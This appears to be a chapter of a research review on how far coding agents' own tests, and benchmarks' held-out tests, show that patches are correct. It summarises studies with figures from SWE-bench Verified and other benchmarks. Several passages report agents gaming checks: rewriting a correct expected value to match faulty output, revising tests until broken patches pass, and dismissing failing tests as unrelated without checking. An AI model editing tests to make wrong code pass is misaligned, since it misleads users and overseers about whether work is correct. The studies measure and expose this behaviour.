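The expected value in a test should come from the issue. Once an agent has written a patch, it can more easily copy whatever value the patched code returns. A test that expects that value will pass on the patch whether or not the patch is correct. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues described earlier, tests written after faulty code exposed fewer of its faults than tests written before it, which is consistent with this kind of copying.

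In one case from the finite-element study, Kimi K3 was writing code for another kind of metal behaviour, and its test contained the correct expected stress. When the code returned a different value, Kimi K3 left the code unchanged and replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the code's output. The revised tests passed, but the code failed three of the five held-out checks. In 30 of the 249 failed runs (12.0%), the agent similarly changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to explain away a discrepancy.

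In Google's bug-repair experiment on cogeneration, Cheng and colleagues inspected 63 failed trajectories from agents that could write the patch and test in any order. Some agents revised their tests until a broken patch passed. Others fitted the patch to an incomplete test, so it missed cases that the developers' test covered. The researchers call this interference between the patch and the test, and both kinds can occur in one trajectory. They don't report how many of the 63 trajectories it affected.

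A failing test shows that the test and the patch disagree, but not which is wrong. Changing the test is often the right decision, since more than a quarter of the tests in the 433-issue experiment were wrong even in their final form. Cheng and colleagues also saw agents abandon a correct patch because an unrelated or unreliable test had failed. To tell whether the test or the patch is wrong, the agent has to go back to the issue and work out the expected value again. If it looks only at the code, the quickest way to make the test pass is to edit one number in the test.

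### When a pass ends the search

A poor test does limited harm if the agent keeps looking for problems after it passes. Cheng and colleagues found that a pass sometimes led the agent to stop looking. In some trajectories, the agent wrote an incorrect patch and then a test that would have failed on the developers' patch. When the test passed, the agent did not examine the test or its own patch any further.

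In the larger BOBA experiment, agents ran tests before 97% of about 55,000 submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the held-out tests for their request almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). Of the submissions that failed, 59% came after a passing run. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that a passing run leads agents to treat a request as complete, and that agents test what they wrote instead of what the request asked for.

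Stopping early harms later work that depends on the patch. A request that started from code with an undetected failure was about twice as likely to fail as one that started from clean code. Part of the difference arises because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, but three of the models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they attempted the same requests from the developers' own code. Agents seldom found the original mistake later. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a series ever passed again.

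A passing test result can also be out of date by the time the agent submits its code. In 15 of the failed finite-element runs, the agent passed its tests, edited the code again and submitted the new version without testing it. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, changed how its program added up the permanent stretching of a metal bar, and the new version returned a negative total, which is physically impossible. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from a simple scaffold that accepted a submission if the agent's most recent run had ended without an error, without checking that the agent was submitting the code it had just run.

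### Models reviewing their own and others' code

A model that has missed a mistake in its own patch might still notice it when reading the code afresh. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with ten models, using each as both author and reviewer. They took 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations in fresh sessions, without being told which model had written them, and could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

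Overall the reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. They went wrong in two different ways, as this selection shows:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
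| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted nearly everything. The three GPT models rejected much more, but rejected correct code about as often as wrong code. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged both halves of a pair correctly less than a fifth of the time.

The GPT models were far more lenient with their own work, accepting 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other authors'. This looks like another effect of the shared misreading, since a reviewer that understands a request in the same way as the author will see nothing wrong. But these models also rejected less of their own correct code, 14% to 34% compared with 45% to 61% of other authors'. Both differences are roughly 30 percentage points, so the models were no better or worse at telling right from wrong in their own code. They may prefer code that resembles what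 they would have written. The preference was much smaller among the other reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other authors', and four models showed no clear difference.

The reviewers' tests rarely distinguished wrong code from correct code. In at least 94% of reviews, the reviewer wrote tests that ran and exercised the code, but those tests failed on the wrong implementation and passed on the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer. Some of the code counted as wrong may be defensible. When another model re-examined the most doubtful of the 4,787 failed requests in the main experiment, it attributed 795 of them, about 17% of the total, to held-out tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. That share is far too small to explain why most reviewers accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong code.

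### A contrary result with precise specifications

Sion and April looked for shared misreadings and found none. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 specifications for three small Python services (documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans), each with ten requirements. The model wrote a program and tests five times for each service, and all 15 programs passed the held-out tests. The reference program failed 0.6% of the model's tests. This is far below the error rate in the 433-issue experiment, although that experiment counted one test per issue.

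The model's tests did have gaps. Because every program was correct, the researchers measured the gaps using 46 faults that they and two other language models had planted in the reference programs. Each fault was a small edit to one place in the code. The model's tests caught 85% of them on average, but never caught one that affected payment retries. A client attaches a label to a payment so that a retry doesn't create a second charge. The specification tied this label to the user, and the model's program did so in every run. But the model never tested this, so its tests also passed on a version that tied the label to the login session. With that version, a user who logged in again and retried a payment could pay twice.

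Such gaps matter when the agent gets the untested part wrong, or when somebody later changes a program that was correct when submitted.

The precise specifications probably explain much of the difference from bug repair. After a trial run, the researchers rewrote one specification to state several subtle rules exactly, including the one about payment labels. A typical bug report is much less exact, and the agent also has to find the faulty code in a large repository. Sion and April themselves suggest that a strong model and precise specifications may have suppressed the other kinds of failure.

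Fifteen runs are also too few to show that shared misreadings have disappeared. The finite-element tasks had detailed specifications too, and 71 runs, about 8% of those that produced a submission, had a shared error. If shared errors were as common in the three services, 15 independent runs would still have about a 30% chance of containing none.

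## What a pass on the agent's own test tells you

A patch is more likely to be correct when the agent's own test passes, but how much more likely depends on how often wrong patches also pass. In Google's cogeneration experiment, a correct patch was about 3.6 times as likely as a wrong one to come with a candidate test. In two 2026 studies of agents, their tests passed almost as often before wrong submissions as before correct ones, so a pass was very weak evidence. Tests can also help choose between several patches for one bug, but filtering strictly by test results discards many correct patches.

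### Precision, recall and the likelihood ratio

In the web shop, the patch that rounds up and the one that just deletes the `+ 1` both pass `reproduce.py`, so a pass gives no reason to prefer either. With a second assertion for 25 results, a pass would settle the matter. Most tests fall somewhere in between, and three numbers describe how useful they are:

- Precision is the share of passing patches that are correct.
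- Recall is the share of correct patches that pass.
- The likelihood ratio is the share of correct patches that pass, divided by the share of wrong patches that pass.

Users mostly care about precision, because they want to know how far to trust a patch that has passed. But precision depends on the agent as well as the test. If 90% of an agent's patches are correct, a test that passes on every patch has a precision of 90%, even though its likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass adds no information about whether the patch is correct.

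The odds that a patch is correct after it passes a test equal the odds before the test multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio. If an agent's patches are correct half the time, the odds start at 1 to 1. A pass on a test with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the patch is correct.

### Google's figures, worked through

Cheng and colleagues report how often Passerine's patches passed the developers' held-out test, depending on what kind of test the agent had included:

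| Attempts counted | Free order | Test first | Test last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All attempts | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| No test in the patch | 14% | 19% | 11% |
| Any test in the patch | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| Candidate test | 44% | 48% | 43% |
| Candidate test whose failure a model judged relevant to the bug | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Fail-to-pass test | 77% | 70% | 82% |

The last row has the most impressive result, but it depends on the developers' fix, which doesn't exist yet for a new bug. An agent can identify only candidate tests. Among the free-order attempts, the share of correct patches was 18% overall and 44% with a candidate test. Asking a language model whether the test had failed for the right reason raised that share by only one more percentage point.

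Candidate tests had a recall of 41% in the free-order attempts. Together with the 18% and the 44%, this is enough to fill in a table for 1,000 typical attempts:

| | Candidate test | No candidate test | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch is correct | 74 | 106 | 180 |
| Patch is wrong | 94 | 726 | 820 |
| Total | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 correct patches, 74 (41%) have a candidate test. Those 74 make up 44% of all the patches with a candidate test, so 168 patches have one, and 94 of those are wrong. A candidate test therefore accompanies 41% of the correct patches and 11.5% (94 / 820) of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6.

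The same calculation gives about 15 for a fail-to-pass test, so much of the possible evidence is lost without a reference patch. For candidate tests in the other two orders, it gives about 4.5 when the agent wrote the test first and 3.4 when it wrote the test last. The difference is modest but fits the earlier observation that a test written after the patch passes more easily.

### What the ratio would mean for a stronger agent

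Suppose a newer agent's patches are correct 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. If its candidate tests were as informative as Passerine's, a pass would raise the odds to 10.8 to 1, or about 92%, so roughly one passing patch in twelve would still be wrong. If the agent produced no candidate test, the chance of a correct patch would drop to about 67%.

The ratio may not carry over. Many of Passerine's attempts ran out of steps, so a candidate test partly indicated that the agent had finished, which a stronger agent does on nearly every attempt. Differences in difficulty between bugs also explain some of the link between good patches and good tests, as noted earlier, but not all of it, because Cheng and colleagues also found candidate tests useful when comparing attempts at the same bug.

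The likelihood ratio for a fail-to-pass test was much lower in the 433-issue experiment in the previous section, at 1.8 compared with 15 at Google. OpenHands wrote a fail-to-pass test for 87% of the issues it patched correctly and for 48% of those it patched wrongly.

Tests by one agent often share a misreading or try similar inputs, so a second pass usually adds less evidence than the first. Multiplying the ratio once for every passing test would therefore usually overstate the evidence. Two passes at 3.6 each would give 13 only if the tests erred independently.

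### Tests that pass almost as often on wrong code

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, found that a pass on the agent's own tests was a much weaker signal in a different kind of task. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built 73 software features in two to ten successive stages. Each agent continued from its own earlier code and never saw the results of the held-out tests. The researchers recorded whether the agent's last test run in each stage passed or failed.

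The code passed the held-out tests for new behaviour in 50.4% of all stages, including 52.7% of those that ended green and 45.2% of those that ended red. The gap was similar when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, at 52.9% after green and 47.9% after red. For Claude Opus 5.5, the two rates were almost equal, at 68.6% and 68.1%.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or pre-existing. It ran the same test on the stage's starting code to check this in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of the other explanations were probably right, since nearly half of the 367 stages passed the held-out tests.

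Stages that ended green, with the agent's own tests passing, passed the held-out tests only one or two percentage points more often than stages overall, whether the previous stage had passed or failed. After a failed stage, 24.5% of the 713 green stages passed, compared with 22.6% of all stages. After a passed stage, the figures were 71.3% and 70.2%. The much lower pass rate after a failure comes mainly from building on faulty code, which the agents' tests seldom revisited, rather than from the tests becoming less reliable.

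Among agents compared on the same stage, 50.4% passed the held-out tests when their own checks exercised every requirement, and 38.5% passed when their checks exercised only some. This gap is bigger than the one between agents whose checks passed and agents whose checks failed, though agents that test thoroughly may also write better code.

These tasks were much larger than most bug fixes. In a typical stage, the developers' own version changed 426 lines of source code, and an agent's last test run could easily miss most of them. A reproduction test for a small bug covers a larger share of the change, so passing it should usually be stronger evidence that the patch is correct.

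Still, the BOBA experiment gives a similar result on requests that agents mostly completed. Cuadron and Gupta found a failure rate of 8.3% after a passing run and 8.6% overall, which works out to a likelihood ratio of about 1.04.

The ratio is higher when agents' tests judge patches that other agents wrote. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, asked agents to write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches from earlier attempts by many different agents. The table compares the results, with the shares for the first two rows worked out from the published percentages:

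| Check | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last test run before submission (Cuadron and Gupta) | 61% | 59% | 1.04 |
| Last test run in a stage (Wang and colleagues) | 77% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Candidate test, free order (Cheng and colleagues) | 41% | 11.5% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8's tests on other agents' patches (Lu and colleagues) | 76% | at most 26% | at least 2.9 |
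| GPT-5.6 Sol's tests on other agents' patches (Lu and colleagues) | 50% | at most 11% | at least 4.4 |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense. An agent working on its own patch keeps editing until its tests pass, whether or not it has understood the problem, whereas nobody had adjusted the patches in the last two rows until they passed these tests.

### Attempts that included checks

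In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K2 attempt the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. In 440 attempts, the agent wrote tests, ran them and revised its patch in response. The patch was still wrong in 157 of these (35.7%), a pattern the researchers call self-deceptive debugging.

We can't tell much about the value of the checks from that figure alone. The model failed 36.8% of all issues with one attempt at each, so attempts with checks failed about as often as attempts in general. If both figures come from the same run, 27 of the 60 attempts without checks (45%) failed. That is somewhat worse, but in so small a group the difference could easily be due to chance.

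The 440 attempts are also those in which the agent ran checks, whether or not the checks passed, so some may have ended with a test still failing. The 35.7% is therefore not the failure rate after a pass, and it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for a pass.

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) searched about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified for commands that ran a project's tests and reported no failures. The final patch failed the held-out tests in about 30% of the runs with such a pass. They looked for standard test commands, so their count includes passes on the project's existing tests and can miss a custom script such as `reproduce.py`.

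### Passing at once and passing after revision

A pass means less when the agent has revised its patch to pass the test. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 449 issues. For each issue, the researchers took one patch from Agentless and one test from e-Otter++, both running the same model. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either one, up to 15 times.

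| Model | When the test passed | Patches that passed | Also passed the held-out tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | At once | 229 | 179 (78%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| GPT-4o | At once | 176 | 118 (67%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 22 | 9 (41%) |

Issues that needed revision were probably harder, which explains some of the drop. But in most of the successful revisions, the model changed the code and left the test alone, so any gap in the test remained. One Django issue was a request to display stored JSON data as proper JSON on a read-only page. The generated test covered only one ordinary dictionary. The revised patch converted that correctly, but for data that can't be written as JSON, it displayed an empty placeholder instead of the plain text that the developers' test required.

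The revisions also helped less than the table suggests. One of Claude's eight successes had been correct before the revision, and revising broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five solved issues. When the test was hidden from the model and it was told only whether the test had passed, eight of the 14 patches that passed were still wrong.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a test no longer counts as unseen validation once it has guided revisions. It is still worth keeping as a regression test. But knowing whether the test passed on the first attempt or the tenth would help someone decide whether to trust the patch.

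### Whether to stop at a pass

If a pass is imperfect evidence, an agent might benefit from more checking. Yang and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs and scoring the patch after every command, to see how it would have scored if the agent had stopped earlier.

One of the models tested, Qwen3.6-27B, ran an average of 18 more commands in mini-SWE-agent after its first passing test. Most of this extra work was running more tests, writing new test scripts and cleaning up. It accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in at least 80% of them the agent submitted the patch it already had when the test first passed.

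Stopping at the first pass cut the cost by 24% to 31% but lowered the resolution rate by up to 3.9 percentage points. A more cautious rule was to stop only after the tests had passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs, this cut the cost by 23% and lowered the resolution rate by 1.0 point, though the true drop could be more than two points.

Whether stopping early helps depends on what the agent would have done next. With the same model in SWE-agent, the agent changed its patch after the second pass in 40% of the runs that the rule would have stopped, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping those SWE-agent runs lowered the resolution rate by 2.8 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early slightly raised the resolution rate.

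### Choosing among several patches

A system can also generate several patches for a bug and use tests to pick one, but the tests then have to separate the good patches from the bad ones for that bug. A test that tends to pass on easy bugs can help a team decide which patches to send to a reviewer, but it doesn't help choose between 20 patches for one bug.

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used SWE-agent with GPT-4 to write both patches and tests, and kept a patch only if all its generated tests passed. This more than doubled precision, to 47.8%, but recall was only 20%, so the filter would keep about 10 of every 50 correct patches, along with about 11 wrong ones.

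At the time, leading systems resolved only about 20% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, so without a filter, most of the patches a reviewer read would have been wrong. Filtering looks much less worthwhile for an agent that is right 75% of the time, because precision can't double from 75%, and the filter would still reject four out of five correct patches if recall stayed the same.

Agentless, also from 2024, generated up to 40 patches per issue, filtered them with a reproduction test, and chose one by majority vote. Voting helps when wrong attempts contain different mistakes, but Mao and colleagues warn that it fails when many attempts make the same plausible mistake.

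Google's selector also relies on a vote. It first rejects patches that don't build, fail tests or miss requirements that a language model inferred from the bug report. It then groups identical fixes and chooses from the largest group. Cheng and colleagues compared this selector with three versions that use the agent's test. Each version chose at most one patch for each of the 120 bugs. Recall here is how often the selector chose a correct patch for bugs that had at least one.

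| Selector | Correct patch: precision | Correct patch: recall | Correct patch with fail-to-pass test: precision | Correct patch with fail-to-pass test: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores whether there is a test | 30% | 81% | 8% | 57% |
| Groups patches with and without tests separately | 32% | 79% | 10% | 60% |
| Prefers a patch with a test within the largest group | 31% | 76% | 16% | 71% |
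| Rejects every patch without a test | 32% | 54% | 24% | 71% |

Rejecting patches that came without a test raised precision by only two percentage points, while recall fell from 81% to 54%. The original selector chose 189 wrong patches for every 81 correct ones, and the stricter rule reduced these to 115 and 54. It discarded about 33% of the correct patches and 39% of the wrong ones, which is hardly better than discarding patches at random.

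This differs from the earlier jump from 18% to 44%, probably in part because the 44% counts attempts, so an easy bug can contribute up to 20 successes, while the selector chooses only one patch per bug. The other checks had also already removed some wrong patches. Cheng and colleagues favour the third selector, which doubled the share of chosen patches with both a correct fix and a fail-to-pass test but lowered recall by five points.

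Newer models' tests still reject many correct patches. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. One of its tests was for a bug that stopped the Caddy web server from starting when the `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. The test was fail-to-pass, but it rejected a correct patch because it also required an error when the setting was empty, which was not in the issue. It accepted a wrong patch because it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. Overall, it accepted 49% of the correct patches for this issue and about a third of the wrong ones.

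A filter that requires every test to pass suffers from each such mistake. Another approach is to combine evidence from several attempts, as EGSS does by pooling their tests into one suite before several models vote. A model can also choose by comparing the patches without generated tests, as in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). The table shows how far each got on SWE-bench Verified towards the best possible choice, which would pick a correct patch whenever there was one:

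| Method | Patches per issue | One attempt, on average | Chosen patch | Best possible choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled tests and a vote, Kimi K2 (Mao and colleagues) | 8 | 63.2% | 67.6% | 74.2% |
| Pooled tests and a vote, GLM-4.6 (Mao and colleagues) | 8 | 65.8% | 70.4% | 76.6% |
| A model's judgement, patches from three models (*LLM-as-a-Verifier*) | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

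The pooled tests captured about 40% of the possible gain, and the model's judgement captured about 25%. This difference may come more from the patches than from the methods, because the first two rows use eight patches per issue from one model and the last uses three from different models.

Mao and colleagues also compared their pooled suite with a judge that scored each patch separately. The pooled suite did better in all 12 comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.6 points. The judge could also write its own tests, so this difference measures the benefit of pooling tests rather than just having them.

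*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) gives two reasons why choosing patches by tests can go wrong. The tests may not distinguish between the patches, or some tests may be misleading. If all eight patches pass, the choice still depends on the vote. If the only correct patch fails a bad test, a strict filter removes it before the vote.

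## Held-out tests as the judge, and where they err

Most experiments so far call a patch correct if it passes held-out tests, usually ones written by the project's developers. These tests are more reliable than the agent's own, but they still accept some wrong patches. Researchers who ran more thorough tests on patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified rejected between about 8% and 20% of them. Held-out tests can also reject patches that work, because in about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks they seem to require details that the issue never mentions.

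### Why the developers' tests are a better judge

The main advantage of held-out tests is that the developers, rather than the agent, wrote them. If the agent misreads the issue, the developers have no reason to misread it in the same way. They also knew the accepted fix when they wrote the tests, so they knew where the fault was and what the repaired program returns. Because the agent never sees these tests, it can't keep editing its patch until they pass.

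| | Agent's own test | Held-out tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | The model that writes the patch also writes the test | Developers write them without seeing the agent's patch |
| Coverage | Often only a few inputs | Usually more cases, plus regression tests, but built around one accepted fix |
| Availability | Any bug the agent can reproduce | Benchmarks, but seldom a new bug |
| Cost | Extra model calls on every attempt | Developers' time, plus careful screening for a benchmark |

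Held-out tests seldom exist for a new bug, because developers normally write them when they fix it, and by then nobody needs the agent's patch. The project's existing tests can show that a patch broke something, but they rarely cover the behaviour in the new report. Researchers can therefore use held-out tests to measure how good an agent is in general, but users can't rely on them to check whether a particular patch is right.

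Held-out tests are also not fully independent, because the developers wrote them to confirm their own fix. If the developers overlooked a case, it may be missing from both the fix and the tests, which lets wrong patches pass. The tests may also require a detail that the developers happened to choose, such as the wording of an error message, and so reject valid patches.

### Wrong patches that pass

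In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches from three agents. Every patch had passed SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers also ran each project's other test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes. Those failures alone lower the agents' resolution rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

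Existing tests can't reveal mistakes they don't cover, so the researchers showed a language model each patch next to the reference patch and asked for a test that would pass on one and fail on the other. The model found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%). *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as the share of incorrect patches, but it is the share that behave differently from the reference patch, and some of those are equally good.

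Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. If that sample is typical, about 11% of all the passing patches are certainly wrong, including those that only the full test run caught. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

One of the wrong patches hides a symptom. In SymPy, creating a point with evaluation switched off gave the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even for the coordinates 1 and 2. The developers fixed the check for imaginary coordinates, which didn't work in that mode. The agent CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates. None of the held-out tests included such a point.

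In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests, then reviewed the cases in which an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks were wrong.

For example, a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, had to handle missing values in either of two columns. The developers' test had missing values in both columns. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the test but failed when only one column had missing values.

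Some wrong patches passed because SWE-bench misread the test results. It extracts results from the text that a test run prints, and its software misread some entries, such as those that ran over two lines. With a corrected version of the software, Yu and colleagues found 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had counted as passing. Insufficient tests and misread results together accounted for 169 such patches.

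Yin and colleagues found a similar fault in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, when they checked the graders they planned to use for VerifierBench. Terminal-Bench's software counted skipped tests as passes, so they dropped 35 tasks.

### How far stronger tests lower the scores

Two studies from 2026 wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and used them to regrade the leading agents' patches. Both relied on the mutation testing described earlier. They altered the reference patch, looked for altered versions that still passed the official tests, and wrote new tests to catch them.

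In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also wrote tests for lines of code relevant to the fix but not run by any earlier test. Their tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents.

Li and colleagues found at least one altered patch that passed all the official tests for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). Agents may submit such patches less often, because the model that wrote most of the altered versions had read the tests and was trying to get past them. The researchers' new tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents, or about 8.5% of those that had passed the official tests.

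In one Django task, the fix changed how `escape()` writes certain characters. Another function, `urlize()`, has to convert those characters back before it processes web addresses. The developers updated both functions but tested only `escape()`. The agent Trae updated only `escape()`, so its patch passed the official tests but left `urlize()` broken.

Five agents appear in both studies, with these resolution rates:

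| Agent | Official tests | Tests by Li and colleagues | Tests from *SWE-ABS* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trae with Doubao Seed Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

The *SWE-ABS* tests lower the scores about twice as much, which may be partly because they reject some valid patches. The researchers inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks enforced some detail of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before reporting the main result. Without the 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Wu and colleagues point out that 53 out of 500 is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how many valid patches such tests would reject.

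Even the leading example in *SWE-ABS* is open to argument. The issue was a request for Django to pass the password for a PostgreSQL database through an environment variable, whose value has to be text. The strengthened test supplies a password that isn't text, such as a number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. A careful programmer might well add the conversion, but a patch without it may still resolve the issue.

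Li and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by rewriting the reference patch without changing its behavior, for instance by renaming variables. They discarded any new test that failed on a rewritten version, and also had a language model screen out tests tied to the reference patch. These steps removed 23% of the candidates. They inspected 66 of the rejected patches and found only one doubtful rejection. But a rewritten reference patch is still the same fix, so this filter can't show whether a substantially different fix would pass the tests. Their 8.5% is probably the safer estimate, and is fairly close to the 11% that Wang and colleagues found with older agents.

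### Valid patches that fail

OpenAI, which released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests enforced a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for functionality that the issue didn't specify in another 18.8%.

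In one of these tasks, the tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions this name, so a valid patch that used a different one would fail before any test ran. In a SymPy task, the developers fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The issue given to the agent describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

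Wu and colleagues warn that these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which alone make up 16% of the full set of 500, well above the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks, without the repository or the reference patch, and asked whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail those tests. Both models answered yes for 117 tasks (23%).

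On tasks whose quality was already fairly clear, the two models flagged 89% of those with over-specific tests and 4% of those with fair tests. Their accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. They also couldn't see the repository, so they may have missed code conventions that would settle a detail.

One flagged issue reports that a Django date-picking form crashes when a user submits a very large year. The held-out test requires the form to return the exact text `0-0-0`, which the issue doesn't mention. A patch that returned the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

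Thirty leading agents resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To check whether the tests caused this gap, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the over-specific requirements, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the reported issue. After the change, 1,331 of them (61%) passed.

Some of those are probably wrong patches that passed because the tests were weaker. As a control, the researchers forced the model to loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks also passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

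Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each agent's total, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this gain as an upper limit. The gain is similar in size to the average loss of 6.6 points under Li and colleagues' stronger tests. False passes and false rejections may partly cancel out, so an agent's overall score can be roughly right even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

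Moving to a harder benchmark hasn't solved the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 but withdrew that advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Overly strict tests are one of the main causes, but some tests check too little. In 9.4% of the tasks, this was the problem human reviewers named most often. Several of the reproduction-test experiments described earlier used SWE-bench Pro.

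### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, usually want more from a patch than a passing test. In a study by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025. The patches were for 95 issues from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

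The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' own fixes and would have accepted only 68% of them, though the projects had accepted them all. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the held-out tests.

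Some of the rejected half may still have fixed the bug, because maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's style. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. But the maintainers rejected other patches because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, which is more evidence that the tests pass some wrong patches.

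The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. METR reports that the tests had rejected valid patches for only one issue. This seems to conflict with the 61% that Aggarwal and Hu found, but their figure comes only from tasks whose tests already looked too strict, and some of their newly passing patches are probably wrong. The maintainers may also have applied a higher standard than correctness, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a much higher rate.

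### When the tests stop being held out

Showing a held-out test to the agent spoils it, as in the earlier experiments that supplied the grading tests. Selecting by test results can do similar damage even if the agent never sees the tests. Suppose that each wrong patch for a bug has a 10% chance of passing the held-out tests, independently of the others. If somebody generates 20 wrong patches and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one counts as correct is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A team that keeps adjusting its agent and choosing the version with the highest score on the same 500 tasks runs a milder version of this risk.

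*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) looked for signs of this with more recent issues. The best combination of agent and model solved 22.96% of the new issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses, and 18.89% of those from other projects. The other projects were generally smaller, so they might have been expected to be easier. The four-point gap is suggestive but could have other causes.

Models may also have seen the tests in training, because the projects' code and fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 rounds each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall specific details of some tasks, including the exact code of a reference patch.

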